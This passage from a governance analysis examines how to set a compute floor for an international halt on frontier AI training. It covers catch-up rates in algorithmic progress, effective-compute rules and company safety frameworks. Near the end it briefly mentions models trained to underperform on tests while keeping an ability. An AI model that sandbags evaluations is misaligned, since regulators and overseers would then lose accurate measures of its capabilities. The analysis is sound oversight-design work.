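These totals include every model released up to that date, but a halt stops only runs that are under way or about to start, so the yearly increase is more relevant. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If a typical run took four months, a halt with a floor of 10^25 FLOP would stop around 11 runs if it began in 2026 and 16 if it began in 2028. That is a manageable number of sites to inspect, although the count leaves out models that developers never release.

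The forecast could be too low or too high. Its data come from a list of notable models, so it probably undercounts smaller ones. But it assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into their largest models. Its median estimate is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, which may be too high if other developers resemble Anthropic, which trained most of that year's Claude models with less compute than that.

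Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds set relative to the largest run to date. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute, with hardly any change between 2025 and 2028, although the 90% ranges span 6 to 35. The median is 6 to 8 a year for models with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, and 20 to 24 for those with at least about a thirtieth. The counts stay stable because the largest run and the smaller runs grow together.

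If T is the largest run, a floor at one tenth of its compute would therefore stop about five runs at a time, whether the halt came in 2026 or 2028. If a smaller model trips the trigger, the floor will be lower relative to the largest run. For example, if the trigger model used 10^26 FLOP and the largest run used 5×10^26, the floor would be a fiftieth of the largest run's compute. The halt would then cover more than the 20 to 24 models a year that Kumar and Manning expect to use at least a thirtieth of the largest run's compute. A regulator that chooses a share in advance can't be sure how many runs it will have to inspect.

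### Differences in efficiency on the first day

A fixed floor becomes less reliable as methods improve, but it can fail on the day the halt begins, because some developers already use compute much better than others. A rival's run matches T when

rival's compute × rival's efficiency ≥ T's compute × T's efficiency

where efficiency means how many times less compute a developer needs than some common reference to reach the same performance. To catch every run that could match T, the floor can be no higher than T's compute multiplied by T's efficiency and divided by that of the most efficient rival. If all developers were equally efficient, this would be T's own compute, and the regulator could let anything smaller continue.

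Developers differ widely in how efficiently they turn training compute into benchmark performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that all the major developers were more efficient than small ones. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers and Microsoft 60.5 times, which makes Microsoft about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

Suppose the same gap separates T's developer from C's. With 4×10^25 FLOP, C would perform like a run that used T's methods and about 10^27 FLOP, twice T's compute. Yet C could continue under a floor of one tenth of T's compute or an absolute floor of 10^26 FLOP. The floor would have to be no higher than 1.9×10^25 FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of T's compute, to stop every run that could match T.

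A gap this wide may be unusual among developers of the largest models. Microsoft is best known for its Phi models, which are small and trained largely on synthetic data, and their compute totals may not include the compute used to generate that data. Good benchmark scores also don't show that a model has the dangerous capability that set off the halt. Differences in compute are even larger. In the same study, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so a regulator who knows only the size of a run still knows a good deal about it.

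Knowing the developer would not be enough to determine how efficiently a model used its training compute, either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also estimates an efficiency factor for each model from the ten main developers. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, possibly because of experiments, specialisation or fine-tuning. C needs only a 12.5-fold efficiency advantage to equal T.

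Such cases may not be visible in public data. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6×10^25 FLOP, but it inferred this from the model's benchmark scores and labels the figure low-precision. This method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as others. If Anthropic was more efficient, the true figure is lower, and a regulator who relied on the estimate would not notice the advantage.

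The Claude models of 2026 suggest that the problem occurs at the frontier. Some of them advanced the frontier with far less than 10^26 FLOP, while Grok 4 had used about 5×10^26 a year earlier. Part of that difference must come from a year of progress in methods. But if a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 had triggered the halt in 2026, a floor at half that compute would have let most of that year's Claude training runs continue.

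The floor errs in the other direction when an efficient developer trips the trigger. Suppose C is the trigger model and its developer is 26 times as efficient as everyone else. A floor at one tenth of C's compute would be 4×10^24 FLOP. It would stop D, although D would perform like a run about 200 times smaller than C. It would also stop a rival's run of 5×10^26 FLOP, which would be the largest in the world but still weaker than C.

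## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A floor that is low enough on the first day of a halt becomes too high once rivals learn to match T with less compute. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from about 2× to 60× a year. At 3× a year, matching a given model takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Run C needs a 12.5-fold efficiency gain to equal T. If its developer started with T's methods, that gain would take more than two years at 3× a year but about seven months at 60×.

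### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two rates that can differ a lot. Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's treaty proposal, separates them in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The catch-up rate is the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Measuring it would require knowing how much compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model, and nobody carries out such a run. Researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

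Catching up is easier than leading. A later developer can distil the leader's model, train on its outputs, copy methods that have become public, and proceed with more confidence because someone has already succeeded.

A compute band depends mainly on the catch-up rate, because T already exists and the regulator wants to know how small a run could match it. Frontier progress affects how soon a model crosses the danger trigger and how far a new run of T's size would surpass T, but the halt stops runs of that size anyway.

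Rates calculated from the 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* vary widely depending on what is measured. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the sample, or about 3.4× a year. The least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023, by which time a model had already passed that score, to the end of the sample, this is about 6× a year. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or about 60× a year.

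The last figure is the most relevant to a halt, which has to bind small developers too. It is also the least reliable, because of several hundred models, the one that used the least compute may be one that its developer tuned to the test, or one whose compute somebody underestimated.

### Where the figure of 3× a year comes from

Many policy papers, MIRI's treaty proposal among them, assume a fall of about 3× a year. This matches the result that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, obtained for pretraining. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the publication date and the score on standard tests of predicting text. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

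loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates g and h are how fast better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so g + h is the growth rate of what a given amount of compute can achieve. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

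The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it deliberately leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. Its formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result badly in either direction, because developers with more compute may also have better methods, and the fit cannot separate the two effects. He calculated that growth might have been as much as nine times slower.

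Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capabilities instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

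Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k changes the answer greatly. The estimate is 4× a year using only Llama 2 and 20× using only Llama 3.1, and including statistical error widens the range to 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9×. That is closer to what a regulator needs. But they left out models they knew to be distilled, and distillation is one of the main ways a rival could catch up with T.

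### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

Scher's method needs fewer assumptions. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He set a threshold at every fifth point on the index. For each threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than every earlier model that had reached it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. The slope is the catch-up rate.

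At the threshold of 20 points, for example, eight models set records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model released in July 2025, and the line through them falls by 8.6× a year. The slopes at other thresholds were about 17× a year at 30 points, 210× at 25 and nearly 30,000× at 45. Scher averaged the logarithms of the slopes, weighted by how much he trusted each threshold, and got 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. The median was 16×. Taking other research into account, he settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

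Without the 45-point threshold, the weighted average drops from 57× to about 25× a year. The steepest slopes also come from short periods, in which one unusual model can change the slope a lot. Only the thresholds of 5, 15 and 20 points have records spanning more than two years, and their slopes are 16×, 11× and 8.6× respectively. The 5-point slope is probably too steep, because GPT-3.5 Turbo passed that threshold before GPT-4 but has no compute estimate, so the line starts with GPT-4. Scher is more confident that GPT-4 was the first model to reach 20 points than that it was the first to reach 15, so the best-supported figure in his data is around 9× a year. However, the compute needed to reach 30, 35 and 40 points, which models first did in the winter of 2024–25, fell by between 16× and 26× a year, so catching up may have become faster.

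As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses extra compute each time someone runs it, which offsets some of the saving in training. The longer reasoning does not explain the whole gain, since the two models performed about equally before post-training.

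The method is biased towards high rates. It keeps the model that used the least compute at every step, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set a record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200× a year because of a few entries that Scher later judged to be wrong.

### Shah's objections and the re-run

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, argued that the result was mainly due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so it was no surprise that others soon matched them with less. He suggested estimating two rates, one for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

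Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the average had dropped a lot for removing two models, and he preferred the median.

The re-run did not answer his second objection, that the method was hard to trust because its slopes ranged from 1.15× a year to more than 10^16×, depending on the threshold and on which compute estimates Scher included. He also thought that later models' scores came partly from training aimed at the benchmarks, or from test questions that had leaked into their training data. Scher conceded the points about benchmark training and leaked questions. He replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any exact figure, but that even the lower results were mostly above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× was too low.

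Shah's idea of two rates would suit a halt, because the regulator will know which developer trained T. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Anthropic was already more efficient when Grok 3 came out, but the difference shows up in the fitted line as rapid progress. A regulator would count such differences twice by setting the first floor low enough to allow for them and then lowering it at a catch-up rate that includes them.

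### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Scher and Shah each predicted the least training compute that any model would use to score 65 a year later.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 | 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
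| Shah | 3×10^23 | 6×10^22 to 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The two central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, even though they use different methods. For Shah's forecast to be right, someone would have needed to reach 65 points with, for example, a model of 3 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens.

Neither of them appears to have published a result since the date passed, so the forecasts do not yet help to choose between the estimates. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks in its index, in which case a score of 65 in 2026 would not be comparable to a 65 in 2025. Shah added that even an accurate forecast would overstate the catch-up rate as he understands it, because benchmarks favour later models.

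### Ho's best guess of 10×

The most useful single estimate comes from Anson Ho, the first author of both earlier studies. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI, he reviewed the published figures and gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training. His 80% interval was 2× to 50×. He presented this as a personal judgement that might change from day to day.

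Ho considers the evidence poor but hard to dismiss, because several different methods point to the compute needed for a capability falling severalfold each year. One simple comparison is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies a fall of 2× to 5× a year. He also gives an example of how trend lines fitted to few models go wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold.

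A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks the two main explanations are that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs and that much of the progress comes from better data.

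### Improvements that grow with scale

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists infer productivity growth. The approach works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. If the saving grows with the size of the run, developers who only scale up an old method will appear to have invented new ones.

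Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training old and new designs at different sizes. They compared the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before it. The largest models had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. For each design, the removable part of the loss fell as a power of compute, but it fell more steeply for the transformer. If the exponents are α for the old design and α′ for the new one, the saving at compute C is

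saving ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

The factor by which a new design reduces the compute needed grows with scale if the new design has a steeper scaling exponent, and stays constant if the exponents are equal. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. A power law through these two points grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches roughly 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP.

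Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the total saving with other improvements included. It comes to 21,400× at 2×10^23 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2025. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 846. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between more parameters and more data, accounts for another factor of nearly 10. Everything else together contributes a factor of only about 2.5.

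They also tested smaller changes, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, and found that the compute savings do not simply multiply. Based on their separate effects, four changes should have saved 3.4× together, but they saved only 1.3×. Multiplying the savings that developers report for individual techniques would therefore exaggerate progress.

The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and changes nothing else. The compute saving over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because larger runs gain more from the transformer, but the saving over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, which means no progress. For a halt, the right reference is T. Its rivals use transformers too, so most of the historical gain is already in T's result and can't help anyone match that result with a smaller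 run.

This helps a compute band, because a run below the floor would gain less from a new scale-dependent improvement than a run of T's size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws the same conclusion about caps on run size. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the saving between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155×, or 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×, and most of that saving came from the transformer. Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues counted as a fixed saving of 2×, may also be scale-dependent. Two other studies put the advantage of these designs at 7× and 20× in larger runs.

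The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to runs about a million times larger. Ho calls this heroic and points out that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The experiments also left out post-training and did not vary the training data. Scale-dependence does not easily explain why models improved in the year before his article, when training compute had grown little. Ho thinks better data is a more plausible explanation.

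### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate progress due to better model recipes from progress due to better data. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to large, heavily filtered scrapes of the web. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

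Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. The yearly rate happens to equal the rate at fixed compute in Forethought's article, although one estimate measures loss since the LSTM and the other benchmark scores since GPT-2. Neither estimate includes the leading companies' private data and methods.

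The sceptical essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* implies a similar rate. It discusses nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 for $73, a 600-fold fall from the original cost of about $43,000 seven years earlier. The essay tentatively attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to using the hardware more efficiently, 5× to improved algorithms and 8× to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, together by 1.7× a year.

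Data matters for a halt because it may favour small runs. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model can learn from a bigger and messier dataset. If so, gains from data work against the reassuring result about transformers. Developers below the floor could still make progress by improving their data, and a dataset is easier to copy than a data centre. Synthetic data from a stronger model could help them further, which may partly explain why Scher's rates are much higher than those from experiments with public data.

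### Evidence from late 2026

No later estimate has clearly replaced Ho's. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, had no newer figure for the yearly rate as of mid-September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four existing estimates, including the 2.7× a year for pretraining and one based on the price of using models. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, but much of that reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and distillation. Adjusted for hardware, the fall is close to the pretraining rate, and the paper treats the two as agreeing.

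*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such agreement is a coincidence. It attributes the falling price of using models mainly to developers distilling ever better large models into small ones, which is a different process from learning to train large models efficiently. If so, prices would help those setting a compute band judge how well small models can imitate large ones, but not how much compute a rival would need to reproduce T without access to its outputs.

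AI systems that do research might have made the compute needed for a capability fall faster during 2026. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, looked at public records of algorithmic optimisation in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). Two of these, nanoGPT for a small language model and CIFAR-10 for image recognition, include improvements found with the help of language models. Neither shows a clear change in pace, which METR found puzzling. However, public contests may be a poor guide to what happens inside companies.

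### A range for a treaty

A treaty drafter could defend a range of 3× to 50× a year, with 10× as the central figure. The low end is roughly the historical rate for pretraining alone. Rates of 2× or less come from small experiments with public methods and data, and it would be risky to assume that well-funded rivals will do no better. The high end is the top of Ho's interval and close to Scher's weighted average. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a similar range of 3× to 60×.

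The table shows how long it would be before a run of each smaller size could match T's capability, if its developer started with T's methods and progress continued at a steady rate. A halt might slow that progress.

| Yearly fall in required compute | B (needs 2.5×) | C (needs 12.5×) | D (needs 100×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 28 months | 50 months |
| 10× | 5 months | 13 months | 24 months |
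| 20× | 4 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 50× | 3 months | 8 months | 14 months |

With a floor at one tenth of T's compute, C could continue. If the treaty assumed that the compute needed falls 3× a year and the true rate was 50×, a run of C's size could match T 20 months earlier than the drafters expected. If they assumed 50× and the true rate was 3×, they would restrict runs like D about three years too soon. A drafter who worries more about underestimating the rate has a reason to plan on 20× instead of 10×.

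Post-training is the main reason the range cannot be much narrower. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, so nobody has been able to measure its yearly gains properly. Studies of pretraining loss miss these gains, while studies of benchmark scores include them but mostly leave out the compute that produced them, which makes recent models appear to have used less compute than they did. A model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and as much again of post-training would appear to have used half its true total. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models he studied, but names Grok 4 as an exception.

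Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying this by 2.7× for pretraining would give about 8× a year, near Ho's best guess. But progress in post-training tends to come in jumps. Ho cites estimates of 5× to 30× for individual techniques, and of roughly 10× for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Another technique worth 10× would bring a year of expected progress at once. If T's rivals got it soon after a halt began, B would overtake T and C would fall just short of it.

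## A band in effective compute

A floor in raw FLOP treats every developer as equally efficient. One remedy is to correct each run's total for the quality of its methods before comparing it with the floor. Researchers call the corrected total effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the run's raw compute (not run C from the examples). A is the efficiency factor, meaning that a fixed reference method needs A times as much compute as the developer's methods to reach the same performance. Epoch AI compares having a better method to having more compute. If A is 4, the developer gets the results that the reference method would give with four times as much compute.

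### The halt rule

With effective compute, a regulator would stop any run for which

A × C ≥ f × A_T × C_T

where A_T and C_T are the trigger model's efficiency factor and raw compute, and f is a fraction that the regulator chooses. If T's own methods serve as the reference, A_T is 1 and T's effective compute equals its raw compute, 5×10^26 FLOP.

Suppose run C's developer has methods four times as efficient as T's. C uses 4×10^25 FLOP of raw compute, or 8% of T's, so it continues if the floor is one tenth of T's raw compute. Its effective compute is 1.6×10^26 FLOP, or 32% of T's, so it stops if the floor is one tenth of T's effective compute. The table also includes run B, whose developer is a fifth as efficient as T's, and run D, which uses the same methods as C.

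| Run | Raw compute (FLOP) | A | Effective compute (FLOP) | Raw floor of one tenth | Effective floor of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2×10^26 | 0.2 | 4×10^25 | stops | continues |
| C | 4×10^25 | 4 | 1.6×10^26 | continues | stops |
| D | 5×10^24 | 4 | 2×10^25 | continues | continues |

The two rules give different results for B and C. B is five times as large as C but would produce the weaker model, so the effective rule correctly treats C as the greater concern.

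The effective-compute rule also works better when an efficient developer triggers the halt. In the earlier example, C triggers the halt and its developer is 26 times as efficient as everyone else. D would have about 0.5% of C's effective compute and could continue, whereas a floor of one tenth in raw compute would stop D.

Because the effective rule already accounts for each rival's efficiency, its margin only has to cover errors in A and the chance that a model slightly weaker than T is dangerous too. A regulator could reasonably set f at one half. C would then continue if A were 4, but would have to stop if A were 6.25 or more.

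Dividing both sides of the rule by A gives each developer its own floor in raw FLOP. With f at one half and A at 4, C's developer could train with less than 6.25×10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could check that limit from the outside by counting chips and hours, and would need to look at the developer's methods only to determine A. If the methods improved, A would rise and the developer's raw limit would fall. The regulator would not have to guess how fast the whole industry was progressing.

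### Measuring the efficiency factor

To measure A, a regulator needs a reference method that it can run itself, such as a published training recipe, and a collection of text that no developer has trained on. It trains a series of small models with the reference method, for instance at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and records each model's loss on the text. It then does the same with the rival's methods and fits a scaling curve to each series:

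loss = L + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds, k sets the curve's height, and α sets its steepness. The regulator then picks a loss that both methods can reach and compares how much compute each needs. If the reference method needs 10^21 FLOP and the rival's needs 2.5×10^20, A, the ratio of the two, is 4.

If L and α are the same for both methods, the ratio is the same at every loss, and A = (k_reference / k_rival)^(1/α). Because α is small, a slight difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If α is 0.15, for example, a method that lowers the removable part of the loss by 10% halves the compute needed, and a method with an A of 4 lowers that part of the loss by only 19%. The regulator therefore has to measure loss precisely, and has to measure it per byte of text because developers split text into tokens in different ways.

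The tests should use the rival's complete recipe, including its data, because the gains from individual techniques do not simply multiply. The regulator's staff would also need to be good at training models, because a developer that wants to stay below the floor could make its methods look poor by handing over a recipe with badly chosen settings.

T's developer would have to hand over its recipe too, unless the regulator could infer A_T from T's measured loss. If the regulator used a published recipe as the reference, it could test each developer separately and would not have to show T's methods to a rival.

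### When the factor changes with the size of the run

If an improvement is scale-dependent, A has no single value. Forethought points out that measuring such an improvement takes tests at many sizes, while one test at any size is enough if the gain is constant. The regulator can't know beforehand which kind of improvement it is measuring.

Suppose it tests C's methods at 10^21 FLOP and finds that A is 2. Run C's effective compute is then 8×10^25 FLOP, or 16% of T's, so a halt with a floor at half of T's would let it continue. But suppose A grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. Run C is 40,000 times larger than the test, so A would be 12.9 at that size. Its effective compute would be 5.2×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than T's, and the halt would have let a model as capable as T go ahead.

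Tests at several sizes would show the trend, because A would be about 0.9 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.3 at 10^20 and 2 at 10^21. The regulator would still have to extrapolate a long way, and a small error in the trend could change whether C appears to be above or below T. If A grew by 40% with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach 9.4 at C's size, and C would have three quarters of T's effective compute. If A grew by 60%, it would reach 17, and C would have about 40% more effective compute than T.

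Larger tests would narrow this range. In this example A would be 6.75 at 10^24 FLOP, so the reference method would need 6.75×10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss. The same uncertainty about growth would put A between 11.6 and 14.3 at C's size. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler estimated, the smaller run would cost about $700,000 and the reference run about $5 million. On 10,000 H100s, at the speed MIRI assumes, the two runs would take about nine days in total. The reference run would be larger than run D, so a halt with a low floor would need an exemption for the regulator's tests.

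Real improvements have behaved like this. According to Forethought, Chinchilla scaling makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more. A test at 10^20 FLOP would have found an A of about 1. Small tests can also overestimate A. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering training data helps small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A regulator that tested a heavily filtered dataset on small models might stop a large run whose true A was no higher than T's.

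The choice of reference also matters when A depends on size. If A is constant, changing the reference multiplies every developer's A by the same amount and leaves the comparison with T unchanged. But suppose A varies with size, the regulator used the much older LSTM design as its reference, and C's developer had exactly T's methods. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, T would get a higher A than C only because it is larger, and C's share of T's effective compute would fall from 8% to about 3%. Using a modern recipe close to T's as the reference would avoid most of this distortion.

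All of these tests concern pretraining. Forethought knows of no formula that relates compute to efficiency gains for reinforcement learning, and suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly or not at all in small models. If so, small tests could miss much of a developer's advantage in post-training.

### How AI companies used effective compute

The leading companies have tried using effective compute in their safety policies, mostly to decide when to test a model. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which it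 would become a real concern. Its effective compute could then grow fourfold between tests without reaching that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, with tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set the longest interval, aiming for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model with about 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters. This is roughly the square root of six, as expected if a developer increases parameters and data together.

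If a company's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, its effective compute would double in about four months, quadruple in about eight and grow sixfold in about ten.

The metric proved hard to use even inside a company. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

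Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but called measuring effective compute an open research question. The company planned to track it during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. It could not express gains from fine-tuning and prompting in the same units, so it counted them in calendar time and retested after six months' worth had accumulated.

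Version 2.2 also included a rule similar to a scale-wide halt, but only for Anthropic's own models. If one model required stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause the training of any other model with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least the same effective compute. This corresponds to f = 1 in the halt rule. A company can work with so little margin because it can check its own model throughout pretraining and stop as soon as it matches the first one. A regulator that has to decide in advance about other developers' runs would need a lower f.

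Anthropic and OpenAI have since stopped using these multiples to schedule tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to do an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not define that phrase in terms of effective compute. The ninefold yearly growth in the example above comes from a footnote in version 3.4 that illustrates what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean.

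Anthropic also dropped its promise to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A scale-wide halt would address that concern by binding every developer.

Under its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability that the company can't yet adequately safeguard against, including every frontier model it plans to release. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes growth in training a less useful signal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting Version 2 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical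 thresholds.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for evaluating broad abilities such as agency, tool use and reasoning as part of assessing risk. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that some protections benefit society much less if other developers do not adopt them too.

The companies had an easier task than a regulator would have. They compared their own successive models and knew the methods behind each one. An error usually meant running a test too early or too late. Under a halt, the regulator would compare models from different companies, and an error could stop a harmless run or allow a dangerous one.

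### The case for raw compute

Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising but recommend that regulators not use it for now. They rank possible metrics by how well each would work in regulation, and describe the ranking as a first pass. The table shows their ratings for raw and effective compute.

| Feature | Raw compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | medium | medium to high |
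| Ease of measurement | high | medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | high | medium |
| Measurable before development | yes | no |
| Verifiable from outside | high | medium |
| How often the threshold needs updating | medium | low to medium |

The best argument for effective compute is that it follows capability more closely than raw compute does, and a threshold should be tied as closely as possible to the danger. Heim and Koessler are less sure about this than their table suggests. They write that effective compute is only as good an indicator of risk as the performance measure behind it, and no better than raw compute if that measure is loss. But in the same table they rate loss itself as a better indicator of risk than raw compute. For a halt, the table is more convincing, because loss reflects differences in method that a count of FLOP leaves out.

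A regulator could instead base effective compute on benchmark scores, which are closer to the abilities that matter. Heim and Koessler warn that scores can jump suddenly as models grow, and that developers can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability. Researchers have not agreed on whether to test a model before or after post-training, or on which prompting techniques to allow. Heim and Koessler think that if researchers settled such questions, effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI, calculated from a standard basket of benchmarks. Even then, a regulator could not use either kind of compute to predict which abilities a new model will have, and a modest increase in scale may produce an ability that smaller models lacked.

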